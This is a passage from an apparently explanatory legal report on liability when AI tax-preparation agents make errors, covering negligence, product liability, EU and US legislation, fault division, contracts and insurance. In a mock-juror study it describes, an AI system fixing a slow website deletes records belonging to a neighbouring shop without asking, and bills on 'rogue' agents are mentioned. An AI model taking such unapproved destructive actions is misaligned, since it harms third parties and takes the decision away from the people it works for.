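Suppose again that the agent wrongly deducted some of the taxpayer's home-business costs and the IRS refuses to cancel her penalty. A preparer penalty goes to the government, so she would have to sue the developer to recover her $3,000.

The obvious claim is negligence. She would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her loss. Failing to update a program for a law passed the year before looks careless. A single mistake by an agent that is usually right is harder to judge, because there is no accepted standard for how many wrong returns are too many. To prove carelessness she would probably need the developer's test results and complaint records, and obtaining them could easily cost more than $3,000. If the agent made the same mistake for thousands of people, they might be able to share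 that cost in a class action.

Duty is a bigger problem, because she has lost only money. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, a financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. American courts usually refuse to make a manufacturer pay for it in negligence or product liability. In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that chartered four supertankers sued the maker of their faulty turbines. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has no duty under either kind of claim to stop a product from damaging itself. The Court was applying maritime law, but most states follow a similar rule.

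Courts give two main reasons for limiting liability for financial losses. Buyers can protect themselves against a disappointing product by negotiating a guarantee or a lower price. And financial losses can spread so widely that a small mistake could ruin the company that made it. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make careless auditors liable in negligence to a lender who had relied on their work. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

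Neither reason fits a tax agent very well. Few taxpayers can negotiate with a software company. The developer also knows who its customers are, and a penalty is a definite sum that falls only on the taxpayer who receives it. These are good arguments for an exception, but a judge who applies the usual rule would probably dismiss the claim before considering whether the developer was careless.

Accountants' clients do not face this obstacle. They routinely sue over purely financial losses, because a professional who takes on a client accepts a duty to protect the client's finances. The taxpayer might do better to argue that the developer provided a professional service rather than a product. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a professional service. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to create a new claim for "computer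 malpractice". But that case involved a business computer system that did not work as the seller had promised, and an agent that completes a tax return does much more of a professional's job.

### False information

Negligent misrepresentation is probably the taxpayer's best claim, because courts designed it for financial losses. In many states, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions must pay for losses they suffer by justifiably relying on it.

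Huang's case shows how such a claim could work, since by her account she relied on TurboTax's wrong answer about gifts. She would still have to show that the company had been careless and that she was justified in relying on the answer. A court might also decide that a family gift is not a business transaction.

The home-business example is less clear. If the agent told the taxpayer that she could deduct the costs, it supplied false information. If it entered them on the form without telling her, she would have to argue that the completed return was itself the false information. The developer would probably point to a disclaimer in its terms and say that she should not have relied on the agent without checking.

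A client whose accountant used the agent has a harder case, since she never dealt with the developer. The rule generally protects only people the supplier meant to guide, or people it knew its customer would pass the information to. TaxGPT knows that accountants use its agent on their clients' returns, which may be enough. But the accountant is supposed to review the draft, so TaxGPT could argue that it meant to guide only the accountant.

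### Mushrooms and flight charts

American product liability law generally holds a manufacturer strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of how careful it was, if a product leaves the factory different from its intended design. If the design itself is bad, the customer must usually show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. But the taxpayer would first have to persuade the court that the agent's work is a product and not just information.

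*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is the leading case against her. Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to gather wild mushrooms, ate them and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book, partly because it feared that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. It also held that the publisher, which had not written the book, had no duty to check its accuracy.

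But the same court had earlier treated flight charts as products. *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981) involved a chart that showed two views of an airport approach at different scales and misled the crew of a plane that crashed near Las Vegas. The court found the chart defective. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), it held a chart's publisher strictly liable even though the chart accurately reproduced the government's faulty landing procedure. In *Winter*, the court explained that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom book was more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

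An agent that fills in a tax return looks more like the chart, because the user wants a correct return rather than ideas to think about, but it looks more like the book when it answers a question about home offices. Its developer could therefore face product liability for entering a wrong deduction on the form but not for explaining the same deduction in a chat. If courts treated the agent as a product, *Brocklesby* suggests that the developer could not avoid liability by showing that the agent had faithfully copied a mistake from an official publication.

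Courts have begun to apply this distinction to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character Technologies over a chatbot that her son had used before he killed himself. The judge accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

But all of these cases involved death or physical injury. The taxpayer's loss would be purely economic, so her claim would probably fail even if a judge agreed that a tax agent was a product.

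A failure-to-warn claim has the same weakness, because it is usually a form of product liability too and she lost only money. The facts could otherwise favor her. If customers told the developer in February that its agent was deducting the wrong home-business costs, and it said nothing to other users before the April deadline, few people would think it had behaved well. She would have to show that a specific warning would have changed what she did. That should not be hard if she could have asked an accountant about that one deduction.

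### Europe's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products put on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defect, without proof of carelessness. It also allows courts to order a company to disclose evidence, and to presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. These rules would help someone suing the developer of an AI agent.

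The directive would not help with a tax penalty. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. Its introductory text says that pure economic loss alone is not a ground for liability. A taxpayer could claim compensation if a faulty agent deleted her family photographs while looking for her receipts, but not if it gave her a wrong return and she was fined. The directive also says that information is not a product, so European courts may have to make much the same distinction as the Ninth Circuit did.

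She could still sue under her own country's law, but the rules on financial loss differ a great deal between countries. French courts are fairly open to such claims, while German negligence law is much more restrictive.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have made a national claim easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the 2022 proposal in 2025. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's output. It would have helped a taxpayer only to a limited extent, because tax preparation is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses and the proposal left each country to decide which losses counted.

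The debate has continued since the withdrawal. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents involving AI agents have renewed calls for legislation. She interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and supply AI.

### When a software company acts for its customer

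A discrimination case in California offers another way to hold developers liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used recruitment software from Workday and was rejected every time. He claims that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his employer and only supplied software.

In July 2024 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The employers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding which applicants to reject. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided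 whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

In *Mobley*, the judge looked at the job the software did and held that the company behind it could be liable. Accountants similarly hand over a traditional part of their work to TaxGPT. But the ruling depends on federal discrimination laws that expressly cover an employer's agents, and ordinary negligence law has no equivalent provision.

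If a court decided that a developer was a taxpayer's legal agent, the taxpayer would have a much better claim. An agent must take reasonable care to protect the interests of the person it acts for, including financial ones, so the rule against pure economic loss would be less of a barrier. But the standard American definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, requires both sides to agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. A developer could state in its terms that it does not agree. A judge might disregard those terms if the company advertised an agent that "does your taxes for you", but no court did so in the decisions discussed here.

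### Bills about rogue agents

American politicians have become much more interested in suing AI companies, though mostly over harms other than faulty work. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that go rogue. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the policy to cause conflicts over who pays.

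Several bills in Congress address that question. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would not help the taxpayer, because a faulty tax return is not a hacking incident.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act might come closer. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* appears to describe the same draft, but says it would help "those harmed" by AI systems, which could include a user. The difference matters because a person who chose to use an agent is not normally a third party.

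The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call its liability rules ambitious. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

On an ordinary reading, that protection does not cover the taxpayer in the running example. She used the agent herself, and preparing her return badly is poor service to a user rather than an action against a third party. A client whose accountant used the agent could more plausibly call herself a third party, since she had no dealings with the developer, but a mistake in her return is not obviously an action "against" her. A bill meant to cover faulty work would need to do so explicitly.

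Senator Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from liability when professionals use their products for clients. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project advised on the bill and tentatively endorsed it, pointed out that a developer could keep its specifications secret by giving up this protection, as VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports.

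### Should the developer pay for every error?

Congress or the courts could solve most of the taxpayer's problems by making developers strictly liable for losses caused by faulty work, including purely financial losses. She would not need to prove carelessness or pay for a search through test records. The developer would have to pay for the losses from each error, so it would prevent every error that cost less to prevent than to pay for.

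Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, examines this kind of proposal from an economic perspective. He thinks that legal scholars exaggerate how unpredictable AI is, that it mostly resembles other products, and that the law of civil wrongs therefore needs specific changes rather than an overhaul. Proving what caused a loss can be difficult with AI, for example, but courts already deal with similar doubts when a patient gets worse after medical treatment. He also criticises much of the literature for concentrating on self-driving cars and medicine, and so on physical injury, when most uses of AI carry no such risk.

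Herbosch argues that strict liability works best when the company is in the best position to prevent the harm and the victim's own care makes no difference. Strict liability gives the company a strong reason to be careful but the victim none. A negligence rule encourages both to be careful, because the victim bears whatever loss remains once the company has taken reasonable care. But under that rule, a careful company has no reason to limit how widely people use its product, even for risky jobs. Herbosch notes that harm from AI agents usually depends on what several people do, including the victim.

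Tax fits that description, because the taxpayer supplies the facts and can look at the return before signing it. If the developer had to reimburse every penalty, the taxpayer could also press the agent to claim doubtful deductions at the developer's expense. A strict rule would need at least some exceptions for users who supplied false information or pushed for an aggressive claim, and disputes over those exceptions would bring back some of the cost and delay the rule was supposed to remove.

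Another objection is that strict liability would raise prices. At the error rate in the earlier accounting firm example, covering every penalty would add $30 to the cost of each return. Someone who subscribed to Perplexity for a single month to do her taxes would then pay $47 instead of $17. People who cannot afford an accountant would be the most likely to give up the agent. But users already bear this cost without strict liability, because the unlucky 1% pay the penalties themselves.

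A more serious concern is that developers may not receive enough of the benefits to justify paying for all the harm. Herbosch considers this a distinctive problem with some AI systems, whose benefits go largely to other people. If an agent prevents thousands of ordinary mistakes but makes a few new ones, its users keep the savings from the mistakes it prevented. A developer that must pay for every new mistake might then withdraw a product that made returns more accurate overall.

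Herbosch suggests a narrower change, in which courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A company is strictly liable for such defects, however careful it was. If a developer had trained a tax agent mainly on material written before a change in the law, users would not have to prove that the developer chose that material carelessly. They would still have to show that the data caused the error, which may be hard without access to the developer's records. To recover a tax penalty, they would also need an exception to the rule on pure economic loss.

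That exception would probably do more for taxpayers than strict liability would. If courts held the developer of a tax agent to the duty accountants already owe their clients, users could recover a penalty from a careless developer but would otherwise bear the loss themselves. The company in the 1985 ruling would be easy to hold liable under that duty, because the new depreciation rule was public, its customers had bought the program because they did not know tax law, and one update would have corrected all their returns.

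## The case for dividing the loss by fault or by contract

Several people's carelessness may contribute to the same wrong tax return. Suppose the client in the earlier example gave her accountant a long scanned file, and the AI agent skipped a page reporting some of her investment income. Other firms had told the developer in February that the agent sometimes skipped pages, but the developer had not fixed the problem. The accountant approved the draft without comparing it with the file. The client signed a return showing half the previous year's investment income and did not ask why. The return understated her tax by $15,000, and the IRS refused to cancel a $3,000 penalty.

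Making any one of them bear the whole $3,000 would excuse the other two. A court can instead divide it according to how much each was to blame, or the parties can agree in advance who will pay.

### Sixty, thirty and ten per cent

Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage of the blame and the court divides the damages to match. A jury might give the accountant 60% for skipping a basic check that would have caught the mistake. The developer might get 30%, because it knew about the flaw and could have fixed it for everyone. The client had a clue that something was missing, but she was paying someone else to look, so 10% seems fair. She would bear $300 herself and recover $1,800 from the accountant's firm. She would also recover $900 from the developer if the court let her claim a purely financial loss from it. Another jury could easily choose different shares.

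Under a rough test devised by the American judge Learned Hand, a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies this formula to AI developers. At the error rate in the earlier accounting firm example, the expected penalty is $30 a return, so a firm that skips a $15 check that would catch nearly all of those errors is careless. The formula does not set each party's percentage of the fault, which remains a matter of judgement.

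The client's own share of the fault matters more in some states than in others. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain the rules, several of which they tested on mock jurors. Ordinary comparative fault would reduce the client's claim by 10%. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which Maryland still applies, she would get nothing, because any fault defeats the claim. Many states instead bar recovery once the client's share reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. If she had ignored a warning about an unreadable page and the jury put half the blame on her, she would recover $1,500 in a state with a 51% bar and nothing in a state with a 50% bar.

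States also differ on what happens when one party cannot pay. If the developer had gone out of business, the accountant's firm and the client would split the $3,000 as follows:

| Rule | Accountant's firm pays | Client bears |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability: each defendant pays only its own share | $1,800 | $1,200 |
| Reallocation: the others divide the missing share in proportion to their own | $2,571 | $429 |
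| Joint and several liability: the client can collect everything she is owed from any defendant at fault | $2,700 | $300 |

Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the blame. The accountant's firm, at 60%, would be covered. If the firm had closed instead of the developer, the developer, with 30% of the blame, would owe $900 in one of those states but $2,700 under full joint and several liability. Reallocation seems the fairest of the three rules here, because everyone who was careless, including the client, absorbs part of the shortfall.

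### A second claim for the same penalty

This arithmetic does not bind the IRS. A taxpayer either had reasonable cause for an error or did not, so an official who thinks she was 10% to blame cannot cut her $3,000 penalty to $300. The IRS and the courts can judge each error separately, which is how Bunney avoided the penalty on his retirement withdrawals but not on the sale of his home. Appeals officers may also settle for part of a penalty, as they did with Huang, but that discount does not depend on anyone else's share of the blame. The client must therefore pay the full $3,000 and then bring a second claim to recover $2,700 of it.

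Clients do win such claims against accountants. Todres (2014), in *Bad Tax Shelters*, reviewed about a decade of tax malpractice cases and found that courts generally let clients recover penalties and the cost of correcting the mistake, but not tax they would have owed anyway. Most states that have decided whether clients can recover interest allow it, a small minority refuse, and a growing number award only the amount by which the IRS's interest exceeded what the client earned on the money. Clients normally have to pay their own lawyers, so a $2,700 claim may be worth bringing only in a small-claims court.

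A Nebraska case shows that a court can sometimes divide a penalty without assigning percentages of fault. Roger Frank and his wife sold land in 2001 and owed a large amount of tax by April 15, 2002. Their accountant, Fred Lockwood, told Frank to ask for more time to file but, according to Frank, did not tell him to pay the estimated tax that day. Lockwood delivered a return in early October with instructions to mail it by October 15. Frank first had another accountant and a lawyer review it, then filed in December, knowing that penalties were building up. A jury ordered Lockwood to pay all of the resulting $30,216 in penalties and $7,663 in interest.

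In *Frank v. Lockwood* (Miller-Lerman, 2008), the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed part of that award. The jury could hold Lockwood responsible for the late-payment penalties, because a reasonable accountant would have mentioned the estimate. The Franks had to bear the late-filing penalties, because they had chosen to wait. They also could not recover the interest, since they had kept the use of the money and had not shown that this was worth less to them than the interest the IRS charged. One judge disagreed about the interest and would have made Lockwood prove that the Franks had benefited. Nobody had shown how much of the $30,216 was for each kind of penalty, so the court ordered a new trial to decide that.

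That approach works when each person's mistake produces its own penalty. It would not help with the skipped page, because the agent's error and the accountant's failure to catch it led to the same $3,000 loss.

Lawsuits over tax shelters have produced much larger awards. According to Courthouse News, William Yung's family used a shelter sold by the accounting firm Grant Thornton and later settled with the IRS for $11.8 million in tax, $5 million in interest and $1.5 million in penalties. A Kentucky trial court awarded the family $19.3 million to cover those sums and the firm's fees. The court found that Grant Thornton knew the IRS would probably reject the shelter, which was fraud, so the case is a poor guide to what a merely careless accountant would owe.

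The second claim does not depend on losing the first. Procedurally Taxing's *Getting a Double Penalty Benefit or Getting to the Right Result* describes *Ervin v. United States*, in which investors recovered their penalties from their tax advisers, then convinced a jury that they had had reasonable cause. The court held that they were also entitled to a refund from the IRS. Compensation can also be taxable. Bloomberg Tax's *Accountants Settlement Payment Not Excluded From Gross Income* describes a couple named McKenny who unsuccessfully relied on an old ruling that such payments are tax-free. The government argued that the ruling covers only mistakes in preparing a return or advising on how to prepare it, which would include the skipped page.

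Comparable judgments against tax software companies are hard to find. A user who ran the agent herself would have no accountant to sue, and she would face the same obstacles that people who sue developers already face.

### The excuse California abolished

Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. Under this rule, Civil Code section 1714.46 (better known as AB 316), a developer sued over the skipped page cannot defend itself by saying that nobody at the company told the agent to skip it.

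California legislators acted against the defense that an AI system caused harm autonomously, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had used it successfully. The analysis cited Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an attempt. Two business groups worried that courts might read the bill as banning all evidence about what an AI system had done. Amendments that September clarified the point, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature (2025).

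The final law lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of other people. The developer could still argue that the client's scan was illegible or that the accountant should have noticed the missing income. The accountant, who used the AI, loses the same excuse as the developer but can still argue that the developer was at fault.

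*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, calling it a "simple but powerful guardrail". But the client would still have to prove every part of her claim, and one of the bill's supporters acknowledged that it would not make this easier. The law also does not affect the penalty itself, which is a federal matter.

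### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

If jurors think an AI system is partly to blame but cannot assign it any fault, they have to assign its share of the blame elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that share goes in an experiment with 199 people recruited online in the United States, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four invented cases in which someone had lost $100,000.

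In the first case, a fan used AI and other software to make fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. In the second, a man got an AI diet plan for a friend and added his own advice to fast. The friend, who had a kidney condition and ignored the plan's warning to see a doctor, was hospitalized. In the third, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers, and the friend lost his book deal.

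The fourth was the closest to faulty work by an agent. A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website. Without asking anyone, the system freed up space by deleting records that belonged to a neighbour's electronics shop, which shared the server.

Participants first divided the blame among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that built and supplied it, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some blame in at least one case. They did so in almost 40% of answers about the novel and the server, but much less often in the other two cases, where the company had not contributed to the harm.

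The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked for a new division. Three people had given the same first answer about the novel: 10% for the author, 40% for the company, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI. One of them moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another spread it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, which gave the author 12%, the company 47% and the editor 41%. The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%, even though the company had supplied the AI.

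Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) shifted some of its share to the victim, the user or both. This count assumes that the company should absorb the AI's whole share, so it treats any increase for the victim or the user beyond a small margin as a shift. Under a stricter count, 26 of 95 answers (27%) gave the victim or the user noticeably more than a proportional split would have. A taxpayer who ran the agent herself is both victim and user, so a shift towards either would reduce what she could recover.

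Finally, the researchers taught some participants a rule with a "liability cliff", a percentage of fault at which compensation drops to nothing or one defendant becomes liable for all of it. The rules were contributory negligence, the 50% bar, full joint and several liability, and joint and several liability that begins at 51%. A calculator showed participants the financial effect of their percentages as they entered them.

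The researchers expected some people to adjust their figures to help the victim, but few did. Ten of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed a cliff, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) from people who had learned only rules without cliffs. No single rule had a statistically significant effect. Together, the four rules raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the cliff by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

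Participants who moved a share of fault across a threshold that changed the payout did not mention the money. One lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Another cut the author's share from 20% to zero after deciding that the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault just to reach a company's money. The experiment offers only modest support for this, because participants decided alone, without hearing lawyers or other jurors. In the tests of contributory negligence and the 50% bar, most also started too far from the threshold that bars recovery for a small change to matter. The proposal also would not help when blame shifts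 only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The mock jurors read an agreed account of the facts, but the parties to a real dispute would first have to establish what happened. If some income is missing from a tax return that Magnetic's agents prepared, one specialist agent may have misread the page, another may have left the figure off the schedule, or the lead agent may never have passed the page on.

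Computer scientists call the search for the cause of a failure "failure attribution." *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error makes the system fail. Finding the agent responsible is easier than finding the step, because one agent may act many times. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports markedly lower accuracy for steps than for agents across all the methods it compared, and notes that longer logs usually make the cause more ambiguous. Keeping more records may not help. Zhu (2026) found in *StepFinder* that repetitive and irrelevant entries make it harder for language models to find the original error.

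Identifying the agent that failed may be enough to decide which company to sue. If Magnetic built all the agents, the client does not need to know which one failed. The exact step where the failure occurred matters more when she has to prove carelessness, because she must show what the developer should have done differently.

The problem is harder when several companies' agents work together. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that most such systems do not record enough of what passes between agents. She would require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, so that a court could connect it to a company.

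Srinivasan also argues that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the excuse that the AI acted autonomously when three companies' agents interact. The wording seems to bar each company from using that excuse for its own AI, but each can still blame the others' carelessness. She offers legislators the option, among others, of presuming that the lead agent's developer is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. The client would then not have to trace the fault through the chain of agents.

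Records can also show what a company knew. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts use an AI system's goals as evidence of its makers' purpose, its predictions and risk scores as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of their care. Magnetic's system already produces some of this evidence. Accounting Today reports that the system compares different models' outputs to give each value a confidence score, and sends the accounting firm notes on items that need more review. More of the blame should fall on Magnetic if its reviewer approved a figure with a low score, and more on the accountant if the notes flagged the figure and the accountant ignored them.

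A high score for a wrong figure would be less revealing, since it might result from poor design or bad luck. Companies may also hesitate to keep scores that could be used against them in court, which is a good reason to make record-keeping compulsory.

### Who has promised to pay

A contract can entitle the client to get her money back without a jury or a log. The terms on offer differ enormously.

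OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 included no promise of accuracy. They said users should not treat the output as a substitute for professional advice, and they excluded indirect losses. They capped any remaining liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A user who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of her $3,000 penalty, and would have to win a legal claim to get it.

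TurboTax's *Tax Return Lifetime Guarantee* is much more generous. If a TurboTax calculation error leads to a penalty or interest, the company pays both, subject to limits in its terms of service. The customer doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. According to TurboTax's instructions for claims, she needs an official notice showing what she owes, and if TurboTax announced a correction in time and asked her to file an amended return, she must have done so. The guarantee doesn't cover her own entry errors or omissions, according to an answer on TurboTax Community. She also has to pay any additional tax, under the May 2026 terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

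The word "calculation" in TurboTax's guarantee may exclude the mistakes that matter most with an AI agent. TurboTax's wrong advice to Huang about foreign gifts involved no calculation, and an agent that puts a mortgage interest payment in the wrong category may still add everything up correctly. TurboTax also has an "expert approved" guarantee, but the calculation guarantee could cover only arithmetic and leave the customer to bear the consequences of a legal mistake.

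Magnetic's guarantee covers a wider range of errors but pays much less. An error of $10 in the final tax triggers the guarantee, even if the IRS never charges a penalty. The benefit goes to the accounting firm and is limited to Magnetic's fee. If that fee were $150, the firm would save $150 even if its client faced a $3,000 penalty. Magnetic's co-founder, Thomas Shelly, says the company wants to hear about every mistake to improve the agent, so the guarantee works more like a reward for reporting errors than like insurance.

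Accounting firms can try to negotiate better terms. Nguyen and colleagues expect the companies that build and deploy AI to divide the loss by contract, since both are likely to be corporations with some bargaining power. That is plausible for a large network such as Crete, but a firm of three accountants will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

### When the insurer excludes AI

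An accountant's professional liability insurance may cover a client's claim, but insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These should make little difference to the client, because general liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, drafted a much broader AI exclusion that also applies to professional liability policies. An accountant whose policy has that exclusion might not be covered for a mistake made using an AI agent.

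Other insurers cover the same risk. In 2025 a company called Armilla began offering insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses that businesses suffer when their AI tools perform badly. A small firm with neither this insurance nor an ordinary policy that includes AI may be unable to pay its share of a large claim. In a state with proportionate liability, its client would then bear that share herself.

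### The party that writes the terms

One objection to leaving the division of losses to contracts is that companies write them and most customers cannot change the terms. The rule against suing for purely financial loss makes this worse. A court may reject a taxpayer's negligence claim on the ground that she could have negotiated her own protection, even though she had no chance to change the contract, which limits her recovery to $240.

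Contracts can also decide where a customer may bring a claim. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, used a consumer contract that sent disputes to arbitration and barred class actions. According to Keller Postman's *Small Claims Court as Escape Hatch for Mass Arb Defendants*, nearly 10,000 of the law firm's clients accused Intuit of misleading them into paying for tax preparation they could have had for free. Intuit asked a Los Angeles judge to move their claims to small-claims court, but he refused because the contract gave that choice only to customers.

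Intuit's own wording worked against it there, but few users with a $3,000 penalty could organise thousands of others. A class action would suit them better if an agent had made the same mistake on all their returns. Todres notes that courts have allowed class actions when a firm sold the same defective tax shelter to many clients in the same way. A clause like Intuit's would prevent users from bringing one.

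Legislators can give customers rights that a contract cannot remove. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every US state has adopted, does this for one kind of mistake. For example, a traveller might accidentally ask an airline's automated booking agent for 11 tickets instead of one. If the agent gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel, provided she promptly tells the airline, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the tickets and has not benefited from them. The airline cannot remove this right in its terms, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen.

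The rule covers a person's own error in dealing with another party's electronic agent. It does not clearly cover a mistake by the traveller's own AI agent, and the Act generally lets electronic agents make binding contracts even if nobody reviews them. The rule would not help with a tax return either, since a return is not a contract and the taxpayer can correct it by filing an amended one.

A similar minimum right could still work for tax. The law could require anyone selling a tax preparation agent to reimburse users for penalties caused by the agent's errors, including errors of law, unless the user had supplied the wrong facts. The seller's terms could not cap the reimbursement at the price of a subscription.

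## Whether a user can tell that an AI agent's work is wrong

Whether the taxpayer in the running example deserves her $3,000 penalty depends partly on whether she could have seen that the return was wrong. If the mistake was obvious, she missed the last chance to correct it. If only an expert could have found it, she is much like an accountant's client, whom the Supreme Court in *Boyle* did not expect to spot errors in legal advice. An AI agent can make both kinds of mistake on the same return.

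### Which mistakes show

Some mistakes, such as the Busches' two-million-dollar interest deduction, are visible without checking any other document. Anyone who reads the return should find a figure like that in a few minutes, and tax software may catch it sooner. Watson (2026) points out in *AI Tax Prep in 2026* that professional programs such as Lacerte and UltraTax still run their own diagnostics and consistency checks on AI-prepared work.

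A misread digit or a skipped page is harder to spot because the rest of the return looks normal. A former IRS commissioner warns in The Tax Adviser that errors of this kind "flow silently into the return". The user can find them by comparing the return with her documents. In *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, Woock passes on a colleague's suggestion to open the original file and search for the number. That works for a figure the agent copied, but a skipped page leaves no figure to search for, so she also has to trace each document's amount to the return. She may have to add amounts, because wages from two jobs appear on the main form as a single total. This might take half an hour with ten documents, but Woodsum and Lovett had more than 160 income forms.

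This comparison does not reveal mistakes of law. Woock's team at NerdWallet, a personal finance website, found that chatbots offered an expired credit for a new electric car and wrongly ruled out the deduction for overtime pay. Shibu (2026) reports in *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* that a chatbot told one taxpayer not to bother reporting cryptocurrency income under $3,000. A user could look up each rule on the IRS website, but a return may depend on dozens of them, and she would first have to know which one to doubt.

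A user has even less to check when the agent never filed a form, as Huang found with the gifts from her parents. An accountant can prevent this mistake by asking every client about money from abroad, which takes a minute, but someone has to have put the question on the accountant's checklist.

The easiest legal mistake to catch is a made-up source, because searching for a ruling or an IRS publication takes a minute or two.

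The table gives rough estimates for an ordinary individual return.

| Mistake | Lay user | Accountant | Second AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd figure | Likely to find it in a few minutes | Likely to find it at a glance | Likely to find it in seconds |
| Figure that does not match the documents | Likely to find it in half an hour or more | Likely to find it, somewhat faster | Likely to find it in minutes, if it reads the documents correctly |
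| Wrong reading of the law | Unlikely to find it, even in several hours | Often finds it, in minutes for a familiar rule and hours for an obscure one | Sometimes finds it, in minutes |
| Missing form | Unlikely to find it | Often finds it, if a questionnaire covers the subject | Sometimes finds it, if it asks about the subject |
| Invented authority | Likely to find it, in a minute or two per citation | Likely to find it, in a minute or two per citation | Likely to find it in seconds, if it can search official sources |

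### Asking another AI to check

A second AI system is the cheapest reviewer for someone who cannot afford an accountant. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, tested how well six models notice contradictory facts. They started with 91 invented tax cases and inserted statements that conflicted with the original facts. In one case, a married couple filed both jointly and separately. The models could decline to answer, but the four that were most accurate on sound cases returned the original answer 63% to 76% of the time without mentioning the conflict.

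Sadowski and Chudziak then asked the same models only whether the facts were complete and consistent. The four accurate models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. The check needed one extra request to the model, and its false alarms reduced accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points. A user can do the same by asking a fresh session to look for conflicts in her documents before she asks for a return. But this would not find an error that the agent introduced later, and a model checking its own work may miss the same errors both times.

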